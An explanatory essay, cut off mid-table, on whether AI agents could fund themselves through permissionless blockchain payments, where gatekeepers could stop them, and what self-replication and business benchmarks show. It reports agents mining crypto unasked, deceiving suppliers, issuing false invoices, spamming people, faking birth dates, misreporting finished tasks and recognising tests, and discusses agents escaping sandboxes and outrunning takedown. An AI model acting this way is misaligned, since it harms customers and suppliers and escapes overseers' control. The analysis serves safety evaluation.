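# How an AI agent could earn and spend money without a human gatekeeper, and what limits it

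## What a permissionless payment channel is

A permissionless payment channel is a way to send or receive value without approval from any person or company. The best-known ones run on blockchains, the shared ledgers behind Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies. An AI agent is a program in which a large language model plans a task and carries it out with tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a payment account. Most agents run on accounts and money that a person or company supplies. An agent that could earn money through permissionless channels and use it to pay its own running costs might no longer need the people who started it.

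A bank must identify a customer before opening an account, which in practice requires a passport, a social security number or something similar. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, points out that an agent has no legal status and cannot obtain such identification, so it depends on a human sponsor for anything a bank offers. A blockchain address needs only a key pair, two linked numbers that any computer can generate in moments without registering them with anyone. Xu wants agents to become economic peers of humans and counts this as a strength of blockchains, but anyone who worries about agents escaping human control will see it as a drawback.

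A gatekeeper is a person or company that must approve before someone can open an account, receive money or spend it. A chokepoint is a point between earning and spending where a gatekeeper can block or freeze money. An agent's money moves through four steps (enter, earn, hold, spend), and a channel with no gatekeeper at one step may well have one at the next.

### The parts of a blockchain payment

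A blockchain is a ledger that many computers each keep a copy of. The computers add new transactions in batches, called blocks, and follow a shared procedure to agree on which block comes next. Bitcoin uses proof of work, in which computers compete at calculation to add blocks and receive new coins as payment. Ethereum, a blockchain that also runs programs, uses proof of stake, in which operators called validators lock up coins as a deposit, take turns proposing blocks, and can lose part of the deposit if they break the rules. On either blockchain, nobody can normally reverse a payment once the network has settled on the block that contains it.

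The owner of a key pair shares one key, or an address that software computes from it, and keeps the other secret. The network moves funds only with a valid signature made by the secret key that controls them. A wallet is the software that holds this secret key. Any person or program that has the key can spend the money, even a thief, because the network cannot distinguish between them. Some people prefer to leave their keys with a company, in a custodial wallet, which makes the company a gatekeeper.

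Each transaction carries a fee, which the sender normally pays to the network's operators in the chain's own coin (ether, on Ethereum). An agent with an empty wallet therefore usually has to receive something before it can send anything. According to Xu, the fee can be a fraction of a cent on networks built on top of the main blockchains, while card processors charge about 30 cents plus a percentage.

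A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold funds and pay them out by its own rules. In Xu's example, one agent hires another for a computation and deposits the fee in a contract. The second agent submits a cryptographic proof that it has done the work, and the contract checks the proof and pays the fee. The agents can therefore trade without trusting each other, even though neither could take the other to court.

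Bitcoin and ether swing in price, which makes them awkward for paying bills. A stablecoin is a token that a company issues and redeems at a fixed value, usually one US dollar. Under the GENIUS Act, a US law of 2025, the issuer must hold at least a dollar of cash, bank deposits or US Treasury assets for each dollar of tokens (Aronoff, Calabia and colleagues, *The Hidden Plumbing of Stablecoins*, 2026). The main issuers are Circle, which issues USDC, and Tether, which issues USDT. The token is a smart contract with a list of balances, so owning ten USDC means that Circle's contract lists a balance of ten for your address.

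Few holders can redeem their tokens directly with the issuer. Aronoff and colleagues cite research that found 521 entities that could do so at Circle and six at Tether. Everyone else goes through an intermediary, typically an exchange, where customers trade cryptocurrencies for each other or for ordinary money. Any service that turns cryptocurrency into ordinary money is called an off-ramp.

Off-ramps are subject to know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which legally require financial firms to establish who their customers are. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, issued guidance in 2013 that treats people who only hold or spend virtual currency as users and puts the duties of a money transmitter on the firms that exchange or administer it. An agent that holds its own keys and deals directly with other wallets therefore has no regulated firm in the middle, as Allen, Anchuri and colleagues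 (2026) observe in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of the two fields.

### One payment, and who could refuse it

"Permissionless" has a narrower technical meaning than the one that matters here. *Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains* (2025) sorts blockchains by who may help run them. Anyone can join the consensus process of a permissionless chain, while operators of a permissioned chain need an authority's approval. Proof-of-stake chains are "semi-permissionless" because a newcomer must first get coins from someone who has them. Ethereum is only semi-permissionless by that definition, but this does not determine whether a given payment will go through.

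Suppose an agent converts some files for another program, charges ten dollars in USDC on Ethereum, and wants to spend the money on a server. These parties could get in the way:

1. The company that connects the payer to the network. Most wallets submit transactions through a node, a computer with a copy of the ledger, that somebody else runs. Infura is a widely used provider. Aronoff and colleagues warn that such services can become choke points when markets are under stress, and a provider can also turn a request away. The signed transaction stays valid, though, and any other node can pass it on.
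2. Whoever assembles the next block. Validators have discretion over what goes in and in what order. After the US sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that mixes users' coins to obscure their origin, validators and the relays that pass blocks to them began to follow the US sanctions list, according to *MEV in Binance Builder* (2026). One validator's refusal usually means a delay until another takes a turn. A group with slightly more than a third of the stake could do much worse and keep a transaction out or halt the chain. Ethereum's developers plan an upgrade, Hegotá, that would force valid transactions into blocks, but have set no date for it.
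3. The stablecoin issuer. Every USDC transfer runs through Circle's contract, which rejects any address on Circle's blocklist. Aronoff and colleagues call it a misunderstanding to think of such payments as "peer-to-peer" for this reason. An issuer's keys carry a lot of power: in October 2025 the issuer Paxos created 300 trillion dollars of its PYUSD token by mistake and destroyed them again within 23 minutes.
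4. The people who steer the blockchain. Aronoff and colleagues note that a small group, usually a foundation and a partner company, in fact controls several chains that go by the name permissionless. In *Decentralization* (2025), a survey of node operators, 38% answered that grants or other incentives from a blockchain's team "always" decide whether running a validator for it is profitable. With those who answered "usually", the share was 76%.
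5. The seller of the server. It may not accept USDC, or may insist on a verified account. If the agent needs ordinary dollars instead, it meets an exchange and its KYC check.

Only the last party routinely requires approval in advance. A bank payment doesn't happen until somebody approves it, while a blockchain payment goes through unless somebody with the power to refuse it already knows the address and has decided to act. A blocklist can therefore be very effective, but only against addresses that someone has already flagged. It can also affect how businesses other than the issuer behave. *MEV in Binance Builder* finds that the businesses that assemble blocks on Binance's chain have a financial reason to avoid addresses an issuer might freeze.

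The agent's exposure also depends heavily on the asset. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer or blocklist, so fewer parties could refuse the agent, but it would bear the price risk. A dollar stablecoin removes most of that risk, but the company that issues it can block the agent's transfers.

### Why money matters to an agent

Money helps with almost any goal. AI safety researchers call a goal instrumental if an agent adopts it because it serves another goal. They expect agents with very different final goals to adopt some of the same instrumental goals, such as getting resources and staying in operation. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, apply this to cryptocurrency, which an agent can exchange for computing power, services or human help. They also expect cryptocurrency to attract reward hacking, in which a model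 finds an unwanted shortcut to the objective its developers set, because money is a shortcut to so many objectives.

This argument shows that money would be useful to a misaligned agent, but not that any particular model will seek it. Alibaba researchers did find, however, that their agent ROME had begun mining cryptocurrency without instructions. Marino and Juels propose that access to cryptocurrency should itself count as a dangerous capability, meaning an ability that evaluators test for because it could enable great harm. Some evaluators already check whether a model can set up a Bitcoin wallet as part of testing whether it could copy itself and survive.

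An ordinary agent stops when its sponsor stops paying for it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the next stage as an agent that controls its own funds and has reached break-even, meaning that its expected income covers its running costs. This agent would keep running if its operator lost interest or disappeared. It would still depend on one host, though, and shutting down that machine would stop it whatever its balance.

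*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), which considers agents that outlive their owners, says that such an agent "does not die; it only goes bankrupt" when it runs out of money, and that anyone could revive it with a small gift. This works only if the agent's code and keys survive somewhere and a host is ready to run them.

### Marino and Juels's argument

Marino and Juels claim that cryptocurrency and smart contracts create kinds of AI harm that do not arise when an agent has access to ordinary money. They start from four properties of blockchains. Sovereignty means no bank or government can halt a payment or freeze an account. Immutability means nobody can reverse a transaction or, in most cases, alter a contract once it is on the chain. Pseudonymity means the ledger shows addresses and amounts but no names. Trustless transactions let strangers do business because the contract guarantees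 payment.

The paper derives three kinds of harm from these and illustrates them with one story. An operator tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract.

- Autonomy, which follows from sovereignty and immutability, is the difficulty of stopping or undoing what the agent does. Nobody can remove the scheme from the blockchain, the agent can go on drawing the proceeds, and the contract can keep finding victims even after someone has switched the agent off.
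- Anonymity follows from pseudonymity. Investigators may be unable to trace the scheme to the agent, or even to tell that an agent and not a person is behind it. That also makes it hard to know how common such schemes are.
- Automaticity follows from trustless transactions. The agent can put its gains into a second contract that pays a bounty for some crime. People who would never trust an anonymous employer may trust the contract, and they need not know that the employer is a machine.

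The argument is mostly about what could happen, but Marino and Juels also cite real incidents. In one, an agent named Lobstar Wilde meant to tip someone 100 dollars and sent tokens worth 450,000 dollars. In another, an agent named AIxbt sent about 100,000 dollars of ether to an attacker who had fed it commands. These incidents are good evidence that irreversible payments make mistakes expensive. They provide little evidence about whether an agent could use irreversibility to resist people trying to stop it, since in both cases the agent lost the money.

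The four properties also vary a lot from case to case. On immutability, for example, Marino and Juels describe contract code as generally fixed, while Aronoff and colleagues report that best practice for a stablecoin issuer is to deploy a contract it can upgrade later. Both are right, because whoever writes a contract decides whether to include a way to change it. A respectable company usually includes one, while someone setting up a pyramid scheme has good reason to leave it out.

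Marino and Juels concede much of this in a closing section on opposing views. Exchanges can identify people at off-ramps, stablecoin issuers have controls, investigators can follow a public ledger, and Ethereum has rolled back its history at least once. They accept that all of these would make the harms milder, but they also report that users often get around the checks at exchanges and issuers. Their case is strongest for an agent that holds a coin with no issuer in its own wallet and can buy what it needs without an off-ramp. Whether it can do the latter depends on the sellers of computing power, not on the blockchain.

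### Automation or autonomy

Allen and colleagues raise a sharper objection in a survey that Juels co-edited. They list as a misconception the idea that a wallet makes an agent autonomous by letting it earn, spend and "survive" on its own. They write that people use "autonomous" in two senses. Intelligence autonomy is the ability to act on one's own perception and learning instead of following fixed rules. Execution autonomy is resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown, which is what people usually mean when they call a smart contract autonomous.

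A wallet lets an agent pay and trade without a human approving each step. It doesn't make the model more intelligent, and whoever administers the server can still switch the model off.

Automation doesn't require a blockchain either. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of the security of agents that buy and sell, describes one payment protocol for agents, AP2, that works over both blockchains and conventional payment systems, and another that the payments company Stripe wrote with Tempo, a blockchain. The review grades agents from level 0, where the software only advises, to level 3, where humans set broad goals and constraints but don't approve individual transactions. The scale measures who approves payments, not who owns the machine, so an agent with a delegated card could in principle reach level 3.

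This refutes Xu's stronger claim, that blockchains supply "genuine agent autonomy". It weakens Marino and Juels's argument less, because they are concerned with how hard it is to stop or reverse a payment. An automated card payment still starts from an account in somebody's name, so the bank can close the account and the police know whom to ask about it. Allen and colleagues grant that blockchain payments are more neutral and more resistant to censorship than central systems.

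People can try to stop an agent by cutting off its money or by switching off its server. Cutting off the money works much better when a central company handles the payments. Switching off the server works no matter how the agent gets paid, but somebody has to know where the agent runs, control that machine and want to stop it. An operator who takes a share of the agent's income may not want to stop it.

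Special hardware complicates this a little. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot look into. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes an agent that generates its keys inside one, so the person who deployed the agent can neither extract the keys nor sign in its place. The machine's owner can still cut the power, which would stop the agent without giving anyone access to its funds.

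### Unstoppable autonomous agents

In the same survey, Allen and colleagues define unstoppable autonomous agents as those that nobody can shut down. These agents may have cryptocurrency wallets, social media accounts and other tools. Someone might deploy one on purpose, perhaps maliciously. An agent built for ordinary work might also become one by escaping its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and copying itself elsewhere.

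This is consistent with what they write about wallets. Such an agent is hard to stop because it has copies on other machines, and it needs money to pay for those machines. Qu and colleagues write that a family of copies can persist once it starts new ones faster than others take them down (λ_spawn > λ_takedown).

Allen and colleagues cite a finding by the evaluator METR as evidence that agents are getting closer. METR found that the length of tasks a leading model can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs that the pace was picking up.

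The survey cites work by Pan and colleagues in which test models created a live, separate copy of themselves on the same machine. Black and colleagues found that models could do many of the individual tasks needed to spread to outside machines, such as renting cloud servers, but did not complete the whole sequence. Identity verification was a particular obstacle. Those tests date from 2025, and models have improved so much since then that the failure to complete the sequence is weak evidence about current agents. But better programming skill does not by itself satisfy identity checks, which depend on what providers demand.

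Allen and colleagues leave open how anyone would detect and shut down such an agent on infrastructure that no single party controls. Qu and colleagues think cloud providers, platforms and governments can keep these agents rare but cannot prevent them entirely. They also accept that earning enough to cover costs is currently hard, and that this helps explain why no fully self-sovereign agent existed when they wrote in April 2026.

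## How to judge whether an agent can pay its own way

Qu and colleagues write the break-even condition, that expected income covers running costs, as an inequality:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

R is the agent's revenue over a chosen period, such as a day or a week. E[R] is the expected revenue, meaning the average over all the ways the period could turn out. The right-hand side adds up the costs of the same period:

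- C_inf is the cost of inference, which means running the language model. The agent either pays a provider for each token (a word or piece of a word) or rents chips and runs the model itself.
- C_tool is the cost of outside tools and services, including other companies' models.
- C_cloud pays for the servers and storage that the agent's own program needs.
- C_tx covers the fees for blockchain transactions.
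- C_retry is the money that the agent wastes on failed and repeated attempts.

The cost of retries is easy to underestimate. An agent that succeeds at one job in five pays for an average of five attempts for each payment it receives. If each attempt costs 2 dollars, the agent loses money on any job that pays less than 10 dollars. The calculation also has to exclude failed attempts from C_inf, or it counts their cost twice.

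The condition fits an agent that sells its own work. An agent that runs a shop also buys stock and advertising, which none of the five terms clearly covers, so R must then be what remains after those purchases.

An agent whose average income exceeds its costs can still have a high risk of bankruptcy. Suppose an agent costs 24 dollars a day to run and has a 1% chance each day of winning a prize of 5,000 dollars. It earns 50 dollars a day on average, about twice its costs. But if it starts with 1,000 dollars, it can last only 41 days without a prize, and the chance of winning nothing in that time is 0.99^41, or about 66%. The agent will therefore probably go bankrupt even though it meets the break-even condition. Qu and colleagues expect such agents to hold reserves for this reason.

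### From covering costs to surviving shutdown

Qu and colleagues sort agents into four levels, and break-even marks the step from level 1 to level 2.

- Level 1: the agent can use tools and carry out long tasks, but a sponsor supplies its accounts, computing power and money. Ending the process or revoking its credentials stops it.
- Level 2: the agent controls its own funds, buys its own services and breaks even. It still depends on one host or on an account in somebody's name.
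- Level 3: the agent can rent new machines, move its keys, memory and instructions onto them, and carry on there. Losing any one machine no longer matters much.
- Level 4: the agent also revises its own strategies and code. It tests each change, watches the results and undoes changes that make things worse, so it can keep earning when a platform changes its rules.

The persistence condition at level 3, λ_spawn > λ_takedown, requires that new copies start faster than other people shut copies down. Starting copies costs money, so this condition also depends on income. If a copy survives for 30 days on average and starting another costs 60 dollars, each copy needs a surplus of 2 dollars a day beyond break-even to replace itself. If hosts find copies twice as fast, the surplus has to be 4 dollars a day. Hosts can therefore make a family of agents die out without finding all of its members at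 once.

Who keeps the earnings also matters. Qu and colleagues describe copies of an agent that have independent wallets, copies that share one wallet with their developer, and copies that keep a private wallet but pay the developer part of any surplus. A developer can cut off funding to copies that share its wallet by withdrawing the money. Taking part of the surplus slows copying but leaves running costs covered. Qu and colleagues expect that the arrangements that pay the developer will appear first. The developer would then have some control over the copies but also a financial reason not to use it.

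### Two example agents

Whether 30 dollars a day is a lot of money depends on the agent, so it helps to fix two assumed cases.

The small example agent costs 24 dollars a day. It uses a cheap model at about one dollar an hour, the figure Qu and colleagues give for MiniMax M2.5. The large example agent costs about 500 dollars a day (8 × 24 × 2.60 = 499.20), because it rents eight data-centre GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, at 2.60 dollars per GPU-hour. It uses them to run its own copy of a big open-weight model, which anyone can download. The small agent usually depends on a company that serves the model and could refuse it access. The large agent doesn't need that company, but it does need a host with eight such GPUs to rent.

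Both figures roughly match prices from autumn 2026. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) gives the list prices of one hosting company, Massed Compute. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) compares an index of actual transactions with providers' advertised prices. The late November figures come from *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026).

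| Nvidia chip | Kind of price | Per GPU-hour | Eight for a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Massed Compute's list price, 8 October | $2.73 | $524 |
| H100 | Transaction index, mid-October | $2.74 | $526 |
| H100 | Median advertised price, mid-October | $3.53 | $678 |
| H100 | Implied rental price, 28 November | $2.95 | $566 |
| H200 | Implied rental price, 28 November | $6.88 | $1,321 |
| B200 | Implied rental price, 28 November | $9.52 | $1,828 |

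500 dollars is slightly low for eight H100s, which are older chips, and far too low for newer ones, but it works as a round figure for a large agent that looks for low prices.

Mills lists the L40S, a less powerful GPU, at 97 cents an hour, or 23 dollars a day. That is almost exactly the small agent's budget, but a single L40S can hold only a fairly small model. The agent would probably get more for its money by paying a provider per token, because a provider spreads the cost of better chips over many customers.

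### The four steps

A break-even calculation compares income with costs, but it doesn't show whether anyone can stop the money on the way. Finding that out requires checking each channel at the four steps.

1. Enter. What does the agent need before it can start? It may need a verified account, a deposit, some coins for fees or a particular kind of computer.
2. Earn. Who decides whether it gets paid? This could be a customer, a platform that reviews the work, or a smart contract that pays by fixed rules.
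3. Hold. Who can freeze the money once it arrives? That depends on where the agent keeps it and on whether the asset has an issuer.
4. Spend. Will the people who sell computing power and model access take this kind of money from this customer?

An agent can earn more than it spends on paper and still be unable to pay its bills. For example, an agent that earns 30 dollars a day in a token can't pay for its server if no host accepts the token and no exchange will convert it for the agent.

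### How income estimates go wrong

People often report what an agent earned but not what it spent. Qu and colleagues, for instance, cite a developer's report of an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about 200 dollars in a week, or about 29 dollars a day. At that income, the small example agent would keep less than 5 dollars a day, and the large one would lose more than 470 dollars a day. The money also came through a publishing platform, so the agent had a gatekeeper at the earn step.

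Simulated earnings are misleading for a different reason: the simulation supplies the customers and fixes in advance how demand responds to price. A real seller first has to find people who want the product and trust the seller. Simulations can still show whether a model stays organised for months, which running a business requires.

Estimates also go wrong when the tester picks targets known to be vulnerable. SCONE-bench, for example, tests agents on smart contracts that attackers have already robbed. A high success rate there doesn't show how much an agent would earn per day, because outside the test it must also find a vulnerable contract that still holds money, and pay for searching the secure ones.

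Start-up money from a human is the easiest thing to overlook. With a gift of 1,000 dollars and no income, the small example agent runs for about six weeks and the large one for two days. After a month, the small agent would still be solvent and would look self-sufficient. A fair test records the opening balance and every later gift, and counts accounts, equipment and existing customers as contributions too.

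### Testing the parts

Evaluators mostly test the separate skills an agent would need to survive on its own, because they would rather not release one to see whether it does. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the main test of this kind, *RepliBench*, in 2025. Developed by Black and colleagues, it has 20 families of tasks in four groups: obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), obtaining money and computing power, copying the model onto new machines, and keeping access to those machines.

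AISI tested seven models. The best had a pass@10 score above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest variants. Pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, which is a generous measure. It is a sensible way to look for a dangerous ability, but an agent on a budget also has to pay for its failed attempts. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 6.7% of the time has a pass@10 of 50%, and it would pay for about 14 failures per success.

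The models handled cryptocurrency transactions and computing providers' websites well, and they had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money, but they failed completely at a simulated KYC check. AISI concluded that the models would face significant barriers in ordinary finance without human helpers, but expected later models to do much better on the check. Some scores may have been too low, because models sometimes identified the test as a simulation and refused to continue, or reported finishing tasks they had never started.

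Models have improved quickly since then. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covers 11 of the 20 families. The best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5% on them, and two models had passed 60% by summer 2025. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves and keep access to the new machines. AISI had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

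These tests are better for ruling out danger than for establishing it. A model that can't do a necessary part of the job probably can't do the whole job, but AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could copy itself in reality. A success rate also doesn't measure profit, because it leaves out the cost of each attempt and the value of each success.

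### Simulated businesses

Some developers now include business trials in their system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on tests by Andon Labs, which puts models in charge of simulated and real businesses. Andon Labs observed increasingly aggressive behaviour from the model.

The best-known simulation, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives a model 500 dollars and a vending machine in San Francisco for one simulated year. The model looks for suppliers, haggles by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and pays 2 dollars a day for the location. The run ends if it misses that fee more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers try to cheat, deliveries come late, and customers demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year.

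In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 15,515 dollars, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with 11,182. After subtracting the starting money, GPT-6 Astra made 41 dollars per simulated day. That would cover the small example agent's costs but less than a tenth of the large one's. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about 63,000 dollars, according to the *Vending-Bench 2* page from Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results.

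The balance leaves out the cost of running the model. The model outputs 60 to 100 million tokens per run, which would cost 600 to 1,000 dollars at an assumed price of 10 dollars per million. The provider would also charge for everything the model reads, which could cost more than the output. GPT-6 Astra would probably still make a profit for the year, but a model near the bottom of the table could earn less in simulated profit than it costs to run.

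Part of the profit also comes from conduct that real businesses would punish. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes all three models deceiving suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments, and GPT-6 Sol, which averaged 14,428 dollars, kept goods it hadn't paid for. A real supplier could stop delivering to GPT-6 Sol or sue.

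Scores can also be misleadingly low. Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th on a vending-machine benchmark. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the model knew it was being tested and remembered details from the benchmark's paper. It assumed that a supplier's bankruptcy was a set-up and that customers' complaints were exam questions, and it ordered so little at a time that it missed wholesale prices.

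Newer simulations make the work harder. In *AutoVend* (2026), one agent supplies 20 different sites from a shared warehouse and pays for every visit. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), agents run online stores. In both, as in Vending-Bench 2, the main measure of the agent is how much simulated money it accumulates.

### Businesses with real money

Anthropic let a version of Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office in 2025. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked the model into selling tungsten cubes well below cost. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), Wall Street Journal reporters later talked a similar machine into giving away all its stock.

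Agents performed better with better models. According to Andon Labs' own account, summarised in *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), the best models could run a real vending machine at a profit by the end of 2025. In April 2026 Andon Labs gave agents a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Both were still losing money in September, largely because of rent and wages, while a vending machine in somebody else's office has very little of either expense.

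An agent running an online business avoids rent and wages but has to find its own customers. In one of two such tests by the company Bottleneck Labs, described in *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent got a working iPhone app, 350 dollars and unlimited use of the model for 24 hours. It gained five users and no new revenue. Its cash fell by 99.50 dollars, but Bottleneck Labs put the loss at 447 dollars. The difference of about 350 dollars was presumably the cost of the model.

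Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) repeated the trial with seven models, giving each 300 dollars and 72 hours. Together they earned nothing and spent about 2,800 dollars on inference and 360 on transactions. Inference averaged 133 dollars per agent per day, more than five times the budget of the small example agent, even though almost all of them were idle most of the time. One model, Qwen 3.8, sent strangers invoices for over 12,000 dollars for work it had not done, and Bottleneck Labs voided them. Another, Grok 4.5, collected the addresses of about 780 job seekers and spammed them. This cheating brought in no money in three days, which is some evidence against the idea that dishonesty is enough to make an agent profitable.

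The largest and most recent of these trials is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which three leading models each thought up and ran five online businesses, including same-day funeral programmes and video calls with Santa. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that each business got 1,000 dollars, could not send cold emails and had to deliver within 24 hours. All 15 lost money, with combined sales of 826 dollars from 12 orders and a combined loss of 2,742 dollars, not counting the cost of running the models.

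GPT-6.2 Astra came first with the smallest loss, 89 dollars per business, but it sold nothing. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales. Its revenue of about 44 dollars per business per day looks like enough to keep the small example agent going only if advertising is left out. Its five businesses took in 698 dollars and lost 1,013, so they must have spent about 1,710, or almost 2.50 dollars for each dollar of sales. The simulation had been a poor guide to which model would make sales, since Fable had done badly there and an earlier version of Astra had won.

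According to Faisal, 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's advertisements bought something, while businesses run by humans typically manage about 4%. At 4%, with the same prices and advertising, Fable would have made about $1,640 in sales and almost covered its spending, though not the cost of the model. Fable also had only three days, which is very little time for any new business. Andon Labs concluded that models can't yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close.

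Andon Labs supplied the agents with bank accounts, debit cards, card processing and web hosting, so humans had dealt with the gatekeepers at three of the four steps (enter, hold and spend) before the trial began. Questions about identity still came up. Fable refused to enter a false birth date on a sign-up form, Gemini 4 Neon entered made-up ones twice, and Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on behalf of a business. An agent without a sponsor would have faced these obstacles as well as the ones Andon Labs removed.

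### The objection that self-funding is too hard

These losses support an objection Qu and colleagues discuss, that an agent without a human sponsor may be unable to earn enough to cover its costs. They mention that in 2025 the best agents completed only 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Newer models still fall short on some ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

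Qu and colleagues accept the objection for the near term but don't consider it decisive. They argue that an agent needs only one narrow task that pays, or occasional profitable periods. They expect the range of such tasks to grow as models become more efficient and computing gets cheaper.

An average over many kinds of work, like the Remote Labor Index or Epoch's office tasks, can't rule out one niche in which an agent does well, and the profitable vending machines may be an example. An agent could also plausibly profit from intermittent work if it costs little while idle. A small agent that works two hours a day and otherwise pays only for storage costs little more than 2 dollars a day, as long as its host will restart it on schedule. A large agent could give back its GPUs between jobs, but it would have to find eight more each time.

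Falling costs won't necessarily help an agent pay its own way, because cheaper models lower the costs of every competing agent too. Qu and colleagues themselves predict that self-funding agents would push down pay for standard digital tasks. An agent gains only if its costs fall faster than the prices it can charge. Hardware also isn't reliably getting cheaper. In the last week of November 2026, the implied rental price of an H100 rose by 2.1%, and that of an H200 rose by 14.7%.

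A narrow niche also limits how many copies of an agent can support themselves. If one kind of work yields 50 dollars a day in total, it can support two small agents, but a third copy doing the same work would make all three lose money. To keep multiplying, the agents would have to keep finding new sources of income, which is much harder than finding one.

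## Mining cryptocurrency with computing power

The agents in Andon Labs' trials could set up a business but struggled to find customers, which mining doesn't require. A proof-of-work blockchain pays whoever does the required calculation, and nobody checks whether a company, a hobbyist or an AI agent is running the computer. For an agent with only computing power to sell, mining is the most direct way to earn money without anyone's permission. But almost anyone who has to rent the computers loses money on it.

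### How mining pays

A miner gathers waiting transactions into a candidate block, adds an arbitrary number, and runs the result through a hash function, which turns any data into a number that looks random. If the output is below a target, the miner can add the block and collect new coins. Otherwise it changes the arbitrary number and tries again. There is no known shortcut, so a miner's chance of winning the next block equals its share of all the hashes the network computes. When more computers join, the target drops, so blocks keep arriving at about the same rate.

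Expected daily income = (h / H) × B × r × P

Here h is the miner's hash rate (hashes per second), H is the hash rate of the whole network, B is the number of blocks per day, r is the reward per block in coins, and P is the price of a coin. The formula leaves out transaction fees, which add little for the coins discussed here. All miners share B × r × P, the total value of the daily block rewards. New miners don't increase this total, so each one reduces what the others earn.

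Small miners rarely win blocks, so most join a pool, which combines many miners' work and divides the rewards. MiningBoard's *Monero (XMR) mining* lists 71 pools for Monero, a cryptocurrency that hides who pays whom. Several charge fees of 0.5% to 1%.

### Why GPUs earn so little

Bitcoin miners together receive roughly $26 million a day in new bitcoin, based on 3.125 bitcoin per block, about 144 blocks a day and a price of $58,600 per bitcoin. But the mining calculation never changes, so manufacturers can build chips that do nothing else. One machine with such chips computes around 200 trillion hashes per second, while a GPU might compute 20 billion, on a generous assumption.

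CoinLab's *Bitcoin hashprice explained* (2026) puts miners' revenue on 30 November at about 25.70 dollars a day per petahash per second (a petahash is a thousand trillion hashes). At that rate, the specialised machine would earn about 5.14 dollars a day. If it draws 3.5 kilowatts, it covers its electricity bill only where power costs less than about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. The large example agent's eight GPUs, which cost 500 dollars a day to rent, would together earn less than half a cent a day.

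Ethereum used to be the main source of income for GPU miners, because its mining calculation depended on fast memory, which GPUs have. In the summer of 2022 it paid miners about 13,000 ether a day, worth around 21 million dollars. A top consumer card computed about 120 million of the network's roughly 900 trillion hashes per second, so it earned about 2.80 dollars a day before electricity. In September 2022 Ethereum switched to proof of stake, and this income stopped immediately. Many GPU owners moved to smaller coins, which paid miners much less in total.

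Even when Ethereum could still be mined, the income would not have covered today's rent for a data-centre GPU. An H100 has about three and a half times the memory bandwidth of that consumer card, so it might have earned 10 dollars a day in mid-2022. Renting one now costs 2.60 dollars an hour, or 62.40 dollars a day.

The investment firm VanEck (2026), which has money in bitcoin, reports that the 11 largest listed US miners cut their hash rate in the first quarter of 2026 as they leased power capacity to AI companies for 10 to 15 years. An agent that controls good GPUs would probably also do better by selling their computing power as a service than by mining with them.

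### Monero and ordinary processors

Monero's developers wanted people to be able to mine on ordinary computers, so they adopted a calculation called RandomX that suits the central processor (CPU) of a desktop or server. For each attempt, according to Trail of Bits' *State of the Art Proof-of-Work* (2019), the miner runs a series of randomly generated programs on a simulated processor, eight by default, and uses a hash of each program's result to generate the next.

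The programs use features that CPUs already have, such as fast on-chip memory, several ways of rounding decimals, and the ability to run instructions out of order. A specialised chip would need extra circuitry for each of these, which removes much of its advantage. Because eight programs are chained together, a chip that can run only the easy ones would soon reach one it couldn't run.

Monero pays 0.6 coins about every two minutes, or 432 coins a day. At 548 dollars a coin, the price in mid-October 2026, all its miners together earned about 237,000 dollars a day.

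Published figures for the network's hash rate differ a lot. *Monero Hashrate* (2026) gives 2.5 billion hashes per second (GH/s) for early 2026. EconoTimes' *Monero Hashrate Reaches 7.17 GH/s, 4.9% Below January Peak* (2026) cites the tracking site CoinWarz, which recorded 7.54 GH/s on 16 January and 7.17 GH/s on 26 October. MiningBoard's figure of 6.65 GH/s is close to these, so 2.5 GH/s is almost certainly out of date. Using the 2.5 figure would make mining look nearly three times as profitable as it is.

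At a network hash rate of 7.17 GH/s, each thousand hashes per second earns about 3.3 cents a day. A fast 16-core desktop processor computes roughly 20,000 hashes per second, so it earns about 66 cents a day. The table shows what the two example agents would need to cover their running costs, excluding the cost of the mining machines.

| | Small example agent | Large example agent |
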